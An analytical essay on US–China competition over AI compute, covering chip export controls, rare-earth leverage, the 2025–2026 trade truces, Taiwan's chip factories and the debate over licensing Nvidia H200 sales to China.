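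The UAE had a stronger bargaining position because it had money to invest. Fudan University reports that the UAE accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. That would be about a quarter of the UAE's GDP every year, so the pledge deserves some scepticism. In November 2025 Washington approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for two companies, one in the UAE and one in Saudi Arabia.

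Even so, the UAE has not given up Chinese AI altogether. In September 2025 a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model whose first version it built on Qwen, a Chinese model with free weights. American conditions on chips and network equipment didn't prevent this.

Under the new approach that replaced the old rule, the deal with Qatar allows up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company, QAI, and 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. Qatar must control physical and remote access to the chips, and the data centres must check who their customers are.

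If QAI's chips are all as fast as the GB300, they amount to about 380,000 H100-equivalents by the Diffusion Rule's measure. A Tier 2 company that met the rule's security conditions could have had 320,000 a year earlier. For a rich country willing to accept American supervision, Trump's deals are not much looser than the rule he scrapped. The main difference is that each country now negotiates separately, and a promise to invest in the United States can help it get a deal.

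### Countries with little to bargain with

For most countries, the obstacle to building AI was always money. Yemen, for example, was in the same tier as Switzerland under the Diffusion Rule, but its quota of chips would have cost about $1.25 billion.

The argument that both powers are leaving most of the world behind is based on the distribution of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that only about 18% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. Those countries have nearly 80% of the world's people, and much of their compute is in rich places such as Europe and Japan. The United States has about 75 times as much of this compute per person as they do.

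One reply is that a country doesn't need its own chips to use AI. A hospital in Kenya can send its questions to a data centre in Virginia, just as a hospital in Ohio does. Späth's argument that most countries only need AI that is good enough also supports this reply.

Free Chinese models help too, but only to a degree, because the chips needed to run the large ones are expensive. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $25,000 per chip, that costs $325,000. Storing each parameter in half a byte, as Moonshot has done with one of its leading models, reduces this to seven chips and $175,000. A ministry or a large bank can afford that, but most schools and small businesses cannot. They would have to use much smaller models or pay someone else to run a large one.

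The argument is stronger when it is about control. CSIS points out that telling a country it was never going to win is different from telling it that "you are not allowed to try". The Gulf states could offer investment in return for chips, while the Philippines is being asked for land. A country with neither money nor a location anyone wants has little influence over its terms. Its best protection may be the rivalry between the US and China, because if one raises its prices or cuts off access, the other has a reason to step in.

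## How each country depends on the other

The United States and China each need things that only the other, or the other's allies, can provide in large quantities, so both have fewer suppliers to choose from than most countries do.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguish two ways of depending on another country. Sensitivity is how much a supply cut-off harms a country before it adjusts. Vulnerability is how much the cut-off still harms the country after it has adjusted as well as it can. Two countries that each import 35% of their oil may be equally sensitive to an embargo. But if one can switch to its own wells at moderate cost and the other has no oil of its own, the second is much more vulnerable.

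The value of trade is a poor guide to how much either country depends on the other. The US Geological Survey estimates that the US imported about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024. Nvidia's sales in China were a hundred times as large, at $17.1 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Yet a car factory can stop for lack of a few cheap rare-earth magnets, while Nvidia lost most of its Chinese sales of AI chips later in 2025 and still grew quickly.

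### Cutting off and listening in

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article in *International Security*. They argue that global networks tend to form around a few hubs, and that a government with authority over a hub can use it against other countries in two ways. It can cut them off, which they call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard could see every cell.

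Governments have used SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries most messages between banks about international payments, both to gather information and to cut banks off. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure.

A cut-off works only if the target has no way around the hub and the government has the legal means to make companies stop supplying. Surveillance can work even if the target has other routes, as long as it keeps using the hub and the government has the right to see the information. A cut-off can also end surveillance, since a bank disconnected from SWIFT no longer sends messages through it for the government to read.

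The United States has had the legal means to restrict supplies for decades. Its rules apply to foreign factories that use American technology, which is how it stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei in 2020. China acquired similar powers more recently. In 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat, it held up rare-earth shipments to Japan for weeks while denying an embargo. It passed a general export control law in 2020, and by 2025 it could restrict rare earths openly, through published notices and licences. Licensing also gives China information about foreign companies, and the Financial Times reported in 2025 that Chinese officials were asking foreign buyers for production details and lists of customers.

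### What a cut-off costs

A simple measure of the damage is

loss = monthly loss × (months to find a substitute − months of stock).

If a country's stock lasts longer than its search for a substitute, the loss is zero. The monthly loss corresponds roughly to sensitivity, and the length of the search is a large part of vulnerability. In the table, country A depends on country B for magnets, and B depends on A for chips. The numbers are illustrative.

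| | A loses its magnets | B loses its chips |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly loss once stocks run out | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Months to find a substitute | 24 | 60 |
| Months of stock | 3 | 6 |
| Loss after one year | $90 billion | $30 billion |
| Total loss | $210 billion | $270 billion |

A suffers more in the first year, and B's losses don't overtake A's until the end of the fourth. A short dispute therefore favours B and a very long one favours A, so the outcome depends on how long each government thinks it can hold out. An elected government may give in to a loss it could easily have survived.

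The formula is crude because companies ration what they have, giving up the least valuable uses first, and substitutes arrive gradually. Substitutes also tend to cost more than the original, and the formula leaves out this lasting extra cost, which Keohane and Nye would count as part of vulnerability.

A hypothetical example helps to explain why using a chokepoint weakens it. Suppose country A buys magnets from country B but could spend $20 billion on its own magnet factories. The factories would cut the time A needs to find a substitute from 24 months to 12, saving $120 billion if B cut off supply. They are worth building only if A thinks the chance of a cut-off is above one in six. At 5%, the expected saving is $6 billion, so A does not build them. If B then cuts A off for a few weeks and A raises its estimate to 30%, the expected saving rises to $36 billion and A starts building. Once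 the factories are ready, a full cut-off would cost A $90 billion instead of $210 billion.

Developing other sources takes years, and the existing supplier can undercut new producers by lowering its prices. After the 2010 dispute, the American company Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, but prices collapsed and the company went bankrupt in 2015. Japan did better, partly because it financed an Australian producer, Lynas, but more than a decade later it still bought about 60% of its rare earths from China, down from about 90%. The Pentagon seems to have learned from Molycorp's failure, since its 2025 deal with MP Materials, the mine's current owner, guarantees a minimum price for ten years.

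### What each side would struggle to replace

The table below combines figures given earlier with estimates from the International Energy Agency for magnets, the US Geological Survey for gallium, and company accounts. The times are rough judgements based on announced projects and on how long earlier ones took.

| Who depends | On what | Current position | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | US-designed AI chips | Huawei's 2026 output is under 4% of Nvidia's | Five years or more |
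| China | Chip-design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens have about 80% of the Chinese market | Several years for advanced chips |
| China | The most advanced lithography machines | ASML makes all of them and can't sell them to China | 2030 or later |
| China | High-bandwidth memory | Two South Korean companies and one American one make nearly all of it | Two to four years |
| United States | Refined rare earths | China has about 90% of world capacity | Three to ten years, longest for the heavier elements |
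| United States | Rare-earth magnets | China makes about 94% of the strongest type | Two to five years |
| United States | Gallium | China produces about 99% of the newly refined metal | One to three years |
| United States | Lithium-ion batteries | China supplied about 70% of US imports in 2024 | Three to five years |
| United States | Grid equipment | China is one of several suppliers | Two to four years' wait for a large transformer |
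| United States | Sales in China | 30% of revenue in 2025 at Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking tools | No obvious replacement |

China's hardest problem is lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine. The prototype could generate the required light but had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

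China's large share of the gallium supply makes the danger to the United States look greater than it is. Gallium is used in power electronics and the lasers that link servers, but the United States uses only about 20 tonnes a year, not counting what is in imported wafers. A plant planned at an alumina refinery in Western Australia would produce about 100 tonnes a year. Extracting gallium there is not especially difficult, but it was hard to do profitably until China restricted exports.

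China's controls on rare earths work faster than American controls on chips. A data centre keeps running after its owner loses access to new chips, so the American controls slow the growth of Chinese computing power without taking away what China already has. A factory that puts a rare-earth magnet in every motor has to stop when its stock runs out. Chipmakers need only small amounts of rare earths, so China's controls first hurt makers of cars, aircraft and missiles. China's leverage over AI policy comes mostly from the pressure that these industries can put on Washington.

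China refines its rare earths at home, while the United States needs the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to cooperate with many of its controls, and these countries lose sales and risk retaliation. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple, very cheap chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and within weeks carmakers were short of chips.

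Selling to China also makes American companies vulnerable, even though they are the suppliers, because Chinese customers can stop buying. American farmers face the same risk. In 2025 China stopped ordering soya beans from the new American harvest, which hurt farmers in states that had voted for Trump.

### From the April controls to the Busan truce

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world. Two days later China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. Tariffs then rose to 145% on Chinese goods and 125% on American ones before both governments cut them by 115 percentage points in Geneva in May.

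China kept its export licence requirement and issued few licences. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford shut a factory in Chicago for a week. Washington accused Beijing of breaking the Geneva agreement. In late May it told the makers of chip-design software to stop supplying China and held back parts for jet engines. After talks in London in June, China issued licences faster, and by early July Washington had lifted the software ban. The ban lasted about five weeks, which was too short to do Chinese chip designers much harm.

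At the end of September, the Commerce Department extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by those already on its lists. This "affiliates rule" brought in thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October, China responded with six notices, which Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) describes as covering certain superhard materials, rare earths, batteries and related technology. The notices added the rare earths holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the controlled list.

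The most far-reaching notice applied to goods made outside China. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. In practice, China was claiming a say in what TSMC and ASML could ship. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States had long claimed the same kind of reach over semiconductors.

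Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff from 1 November and controls on "any and all critical software". Officials negotiated a settlement in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi agreed to it in Busan on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year and promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soya beans annually. The United States suspended the affiliates rule and its fees on Chinese ships, halved its 20% tariff over fentanyl, and kept a further 24% tariff on hold.

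China gave up measures that were three weeks old and mostly not yet in force. In return, Washington suspended a new export control, although American officials had usually refused to bargain over such controls. This is the best evidence that China can win concessions by threatening to restrict rare earths. But the United States kept its main restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking tools, the policy that matters most for AI.

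China also kept much of its control over exports. According to Global Rift, exporters still need licences for the seven elements China restricted in April 2025. The White House said after Busan that China would issue general licences, which would in effect remove the older controls. Under either account, the licensing system remains, and China can slow licensing again without announcing it.

### Did the Shenzhen summit prolong the truce?

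On 23 September 2026, just before Xi's visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the trade truce, due to end on 10 November, would be extended to 10 January 2027 (ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). Bessent said the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal", and that China was keeping its promise on soya beans but falling short on other farm goods. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed the date on 28 September, saying the extra time would let both sides assess how well the arrangement was working (The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks*, 2026).

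Both governments formalized this in notices in early November. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) lists most of them, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods* (2026) covers the tariff.

| Suspended measure | Imposed by | Suspension ends |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 controls on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials | China | 10 January 2027 |
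| 24% extra tariff on American goods (a 10% tariff stays) | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Export controls on 16 American entities and trade restrictions on 11 others | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Affiliates rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| Fees on ships linked to the other country | Both | 9–10 January 2027 |
| Near-ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | China | 27 January 2027 |

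Reports of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November are less consistent about the truce. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to "maintain" it, which could mean another extension, but also gave January 2027 as the deadline. Xinhua's official Chinese account mentions an agreement to draw up an "action plan" for relations but no new date. Ng attributes the January deadline to the earlier meetings, and China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) found no changes to tariffs.

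The Shenzhen summit therefore did not extend the truce, which still expires on 10 January. China's decision to keep its gallium export controls suspended may have added to the confusion, because China announced it on 24 November, five days after the summit. Those controls are a separate measure from December 2024, and their suspension had been due to end on 27 November, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that China still bans exports of dual-use items to American military users.

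A two-month extension is much less useful to a company than a one-year extension. No company would build a factory because of it, but a buyer might well use the time to stockpile. Stockpiling would increase the months of stock in the formula, making a cut-off in January less harmful than one in November would have been.

The next dispute may start with tariffs. According to Xinhua, China's tariff commission noted that Washington intends to replace its emergency tariffs, which have been ruled invalid, with new ones under a different law. The commission said it would adjust its own tariffs in response.

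### Does mutual dependence hold both sides back?

The events of 2025 give some support to the view that two countries that can badly hurt each other will both be careful. Twice in six months, each government cut off, or threatened to cut off, something the other needed, and each time they backed down within weeks. China's October rules on foreign-made goods never took full effect, and neither did Trump's 100% tariff.

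The opposite view is that dependence gives each country ways to hurt the other. If China did not refine nearly all the world's rare earths, it could have answered Trump's tariffs only by imposing its own and buying less from the US, and Ford's factory would have stayed open. Trade also failed to prevent war between Britain and Germany in 1914, though they had been among each other's best customers the year before.

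The political scientist Dale Copeland offers a way to reconcile these views. He argues that dependence makes a country cautious if it expects trade to continue, and more aggressive if it expects to lose that trade. On this account, the two-month extensions are a bad sign because they give both sides reason to doubt that supplies will last. Efforts to find substitutes are also a bad sign. MP Materials plans to open a large new magnet factory in 2028, and China probably won't have its own advanced lithography before 2030. If both projects run on schedule, the United States will have less to fear from a cut-off while China is still exposed. Chinese leaders who expect this have a reason to use their leverage before it weakens.

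So far both governments have mostly held back. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States restricted remote access to its chips. China didn't reimpose its rare-earth controls in reply, and a week later it extended its suspension of gallium export restrictions. But shortly before the summit it had proposed new export curbs on some of its own AI, drug and solar technology, according to China Briefing. Both governments are still adding restrictions, but they seem to be choosing ones the other can tolerate.

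Dependence may not be the only reason for this restraint. Trump wanted farm sales before the midterm elections, and Xi had a summit to host. Two confrontations and one quiet year are also limited evidence. Still, companies were running out of parts when both governments backed down in 2025, and that timing is hard to explain by diplomacy alone. Mutual dependence seems to have shortened the disputes, though it also gave each side the means to start them.

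This mutual dependence fits the two-power description better than the idea of a race, because each country can stop some of the other's factories, so neither can advance at full speed. But it supports that description only while the chokepoints last, and both countries are spending heavily to remove them.

### The factories both countries need

The United States and China share only one dependence, on Taiwan's chips, and it is the hardest to replace. In 2025 TSMC got about three-quarters of its revenue from customers in North America and about a tenth from those in China. China buys more chips from Taiwan than from anywhere else and uses them in its phones, cars and the electronics it exports.

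People in Taiwan sometimes call their chip industry a "silicon shield", because China would severely damage its own economy by attacking. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion in the first year, a tenth of the world's output. It estimated that China's economy would shrink by 16.7% and America's by 6.7%. Lost chips account for only part of China's loss, since it would also lose much of its trade with rich countries.

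China's reliance on Taiwanese chips is a weaker deterrent against attacking Taiwan when only AI chips are considered. Under American pressure, TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers in November 2024, so China now has few of them to lose. Huawei's chips come mainly from SMIC, whose factories are on the mainland. If TSMC's factories in Taiwan stopped, Nvidia would lose nearly all its supply, while Huawei would lose little.

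Destroying the factories would mostly stop the American lead from growing, and would be unlikely to win China the AI contest, because American companies already have far more chips installed. Suppose the world has 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, with American companies controlling 70% and Chinese companies 10%, a gap of 30 million. If American companies added no more chips and Huawei kept up its 2026 output of 880,000 a year, China would need 34 years to close the gap, or a little over three years if Huawei produced ten times as much. Chips wear out, which would shorten these times, but American companies would still get some chips from factories elsewhere, which would lengthen them.

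Capturing the factories would be no better, because they need constant supplies of Japanese chemicals, American software and parts from ASML. ASML can also reportedly disable its machines remotely.

The United States is trying to become less dependent on Taiwan's chip factories. TSMC began large-scale production in Arizona at the end of 2024 and plans to eventually have about 30% of its most advanced capacity there. But the first Nvidia Blackwell wafers made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Taiwan has mixed feelings about the project, because Washington would have less reason to defend the island's factories if it needed them less.

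Trump and Xi discussed Taiwan in Shenzhen, but neither is reported to have mentioned the island's chip factories. According to Xinhua, Xi warned against "major disruptions" to relations, and Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence.

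## Selling chips to China or withholding them

Chinese companies want far more AI chips than Huawei can make. The United States can refuse to sell them its chips, which holds back Chinese AI for now, or sell them, which earns money and might keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Within a year, US policy has moved towards selling and then partly back towards refusing.

### The two arguments and who makes them

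The case for withholding chips has three premises:

1. The amount of compute a country has limits what its AI can do.
2. China cannot replace American chips soon.
3. The United States can enforce its controls.

The argument needs all three. If smugglers or Huawei could fill the gap, the controls would cost American companies sales and achieve little.

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made this case at a hearing in January 2026, saying that if Nvidia could sell freely to China, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race", as quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes the case in more detail. Its *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) argues that a large lead in compute lets American companies train the next models,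 try more research ideas and run more AI agents, including agents that do AI research.

The case for selling also has three premises:

1. Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep building on American technology.
2. Each sale takes a customer away from Huawei.
3. The revenue pays for American research.

These benefits are separate, so the case for selling could hold without one of them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that giving up the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Trump administration adds that the chips it allows are generations behind the latest, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Sacks opposed a bill from Mast that would let Congress block such sales, ArcaMax reported. The House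 Foreign Affairs Committee still approved a chip licensing bill by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in selling, but the third premise can easily be checked against its accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That was about 2% of its revenue of $115.8 billion. In the same quarter Nvidia paid its shareholders $28.1 billion, nearly 12 times as much. Without its Chinese sales, it could have kept its whole research budget by paying shareholders slightly less. Larger sales would bring in more money, but Nvidia is not short of money for research.

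Chinese officials take a third position, that Chinese companies should buy fewer American chips even when Washington allows it. IFP reports that in 2025 Chinese regulators banned imports of two weaker Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic ones. The bans lend some support to the premise that American sales hurt Huawei, since Beijing appears to believe it. They are also a problem for advocates of selling, because Beijing can limit how dependent Chinese companies become on American chips.

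### From a near-ban to case-by-case licences

From October 2022, exporters needed a licence to ship the most advanced chips to China, and officials would normally refuse it, as ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) explains. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that fell below the limits, including the H20. In October 2023 the government extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever in the world they took delivery, according to Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations*.

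In April 2025, during the tariff dispute, Trump required a licence for the H20 too. That autumn he refused to allow sales of a cut-down version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. In December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, from the previous Hopper generation, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20.

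A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 put this into practice. Officials would consider each application on its merits, as long as the chip stayed below limits on memory speed and "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The TPP limit is 21,000, which is high enough for the H200 and AMD's MI325X but too low for Blackwell chips.

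Baker McKenzie, a law firm, lists the other conditions. Among other things:

- The chips shipped to China can have no more than half the total performance of the same product shipped to American customers.
- The exporter must certify that American customers won't have to wait longer for their chips.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

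The government collects its 25% through a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips enter the United States first and are taxed on entry before going on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains the detour. On $2.4 billion of sales, the tariff would raise about $600 million.

After the administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, some exporters apparently thought they could ship chips freely to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified that the 2023 licence requirement for these shipments had never lapsed. Shipping chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore requires a licence, just as shipping them to its parent in Shenzhen does. Genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had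 until further notice, according to Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*. The guidance didn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips that belonged to someone else.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Renting was legal because BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet is not an export. The law firm Wiley explains this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

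The new rule restricts renting by controlling the chips in the data centre. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That threshold is low, since about 760 H200s, at 15,800 TPP each, would exceed it. They would cost roughly $19 million at $25,000 each.

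Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting the chips between several buildings. The rule also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers years after importing the chips.

Its second part requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

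The rule probably took effect on 19 November 2026, although reports disagree. BIS issued it on 16 November, but its press release is dated 15 November. ABC News reported that the rule applied immediately, while Stan wrote that it would apply once published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November as the date of both publication and effect. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

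The rule leaves several things uncovered:

- **Renting itself.** BIS still doesn't treat renting as an export. An existing data centre that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which is a weaker threat to an operator that needs no more American chips.
- **Small rentals.** A Chinese company could rent fewer than 760 H200s from each of several unconnected operators. This would be awkward for a large training run, but it could work for serving customers.
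- **Recommendation systems.** Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips to choose what to show their users. The same chips can train language models, so someone has to check what the customer is running.
- **Ignorance.** The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows about the data centre's customers.

The Remote Access Security Act would fill the first gap by letting BIS regulate remote access directly, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not yet passed it.

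### Can Washington enforce its controls?

Smuggled and rented chips made up more than half of the compute available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025, so enforcement of US export controls was poor. This is partly because servers are easy to re-export and hard to trace, but the US government has also not always tried hard to enforce them.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is the best-known case. American officials suspect it of diverting chips to China, and the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. ABC News reported that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Huang resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, and Nvidia's board reinstated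 him 11 days later. He told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule and directed BIS to issue it.

Licensing also depends on careful checks. ChinaTechNews cites a New York Times report that Commerce had approved H200 sales to New Matrix, a Chinese company whose registered address was empty. Controls can slow China down even when some chips get through, because smuggling adds cost and limits how large a cluster a company can build openly. The third premise for withholding is therefore only partly true, and how true depends on how much friction with Beijing the president will accept.

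### How much compute would sales give China?

IFP made its estimates just before Trump's December decision. With no chip sales to China and no smuggling, it expected the United States to have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. The estimate is 21 if one counts Blackwell chips at their speed in 8-bit calculations, and 49 at their speed in 4-bit calculations. Nvidia's best Blackwell chip, the B300, is three times as fast in 4-bit mode, but few developers were using that mode for training.

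If the United States sold as many H200s as China wanted, the ratio would fall to between 1.3 and 4.0 with 8-bit calculation, or between 2.1 and 6.7 with 4-bit. (IFP's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2.) The low figures assume that Chinese demand is very high and that Nvidia makes fewer Blackwells to make more H200s, because both chips need the same scarce memory and factory capacity.

IFP also disputes the claim that the H200 is too old to matter. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips. IFP calculated that a Chinese company could match an American training cluster by spending about 50% more on H200s, and that for many uses the H200 ran models almost as cheaply as a Blackwell did. Nvidia's advertised 30-fold advantage for Blackwell compared that chip under the best conditions with the older chip under the worst. The administration's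 argument has since become stronger, because Nvidia is now shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies AI chips, forecast that China would get the equivalent of 320,000 B300 chips in 2026 as a central estimate, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. Grunewald expected about 60% of this to be legally imported H200s and about 25% to be Huawei chips made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips that foreign factories made illegally. A B300 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H200, so the forecast implies about 480,000 legally imported H200s.

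Epoch AI estimates 2026 production at 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei. The rough comparison below uses these estimates, counts every chip sold to China as one H100-equivalent, and subtracts it from what Nvidia can supply to everyone else.

| H200-class chips reaching China in 2026 | China's new compute | Everyone else's | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 million | 23.0 million | 26 |
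| 100,000 | 0.98 million | 22.9 million | 23 |
| 480,000 (Grunewald's forecast) | 1.36 million | 22.5 million | 17 |
| 879,000 (licensed by May) | 1.76 million | 22.1 million | 13 |
| 3.4 million (requested by May) | 4.28 million | 19.6 million | 4.6 |

Delivering every licensed chip would have doubled China's new compute and reduced everyone else's by less than 4%. This helps explain why the two sides disagree about how much the sales matter, since the same sales can look minor next to Nvidia's output and enormous next to Huawei's.

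The bottom of IFP's range looks out of reach. China would have to buy about 9.5 million H200s in a year, for around $240 billion, to bring the ratio in this calculation down to 1.3. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese buyers, plans to spend about $18 billion a year on AI. Even 3.4 million chips would cost $85 billion, so companies probably asked for more than they expected to buy.

The Huawei figure is a bigger source of uncertainty. Grunewald's forecast for Huawei's domestic production equals about 200,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of Epoch's estimate for the company. If Grunewald's forecast is more accurate, the ratio without sales would be above 100, and each H200 would matter even more to China.

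### Nearly 900,000 licences and far fewer chips

On 19 November 2026 Mast's committee published the licensing records. Between December 2025 and May 2026, officials approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies.

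Four companies on the Pentagon's list account for 272,000 of the 879,000 chips that US officials licensed for China, or about 31%. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to companies on the list, but the records don't show that any were sent. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that they are marked "Approved, not shipped". The Pentagon also added some buyers to its list only after officials had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

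Deliveries were much smaller. Reuters found in May that no chips had been delivered, and in July a Commerce official told the committee that there had been "very few" deliveries. Several large Chinese internet companies later received about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales between August and October equals about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each, or fewer if the total includes other equipment. By that estimate, roughly one in nine licensed chips had reached China by late October.

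More shipments are unlikely soon. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive during Huang's absence, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes a more cautious attitude to China after Huang's departure, so his return could change the decision again.

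If China ends the year with about 100,000 H200s instead of 480,000, and the rest of Grunewald's forecast is right, its total will be about 168,000 B300-equivalents, near the bottom of the forecast's interval. Deliveries may have fallen short of licences because of Beijing's discouragement, the tariff, the conditions attached to the licences, or all three. Too few chips arrived in 2026 to test either argument, since sales on this scale could neither cut deeply into Huawei's business nor close the gap in compute.

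### Did the controls make Huawei stronger?

A common objection to withholding chips is that it gives Huawei a captive market and Beijing a reason to build up Chinese chipmaking. Huawei has grown since 2022, but that supports the objection only if it would have grown less without the controls.

China wanted its own chip industry long before the US export controls. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018, when it could still use TSMC's factories. Without the controls, Huawei would probably still be designing AI chips, and TSMC would be making them in larger numbers and to a higher standard than SMIC can. But Huawei would also be competing with Nvidia's best chips for every Chinese customer, and would probably lose most of those customers.

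The limits on Nvidia's sales gave Huawei customers, while the limits on manufacturing, memory and chipmaking tools reduced what it could make for them. Washington could relax the sales limits and keep the others, which is roughly what Trump did with the H200.

American chip sales to China take customers from Huawei only if they exceed the demand that Huawei can't meet. Chinese companies applied for 3.4 million American chips in six months. Even if they asked for three times as many as they wanted, unmet demand was about 1.1 million chips, more than the 879,000 that officials licensed, so Huawei could still have sold everything it made. IFP also concluded that American chips would add to China's supply rather than replace Chinese ones.

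The better argument for selling is that withholding Nvidia chips forces Chinese companies to make Huawei's unreliable programming tools work, which they would have little reason to do if they had plenty of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek plans to order chips from Huawei, and Z.ai has a data centre full of Chinese chips, which suggests that some leading developers are now doing this. Each bug they fix makes Huawei's chips more attractive to the next customer, and those improvements would remain if Washington allowed sales again.

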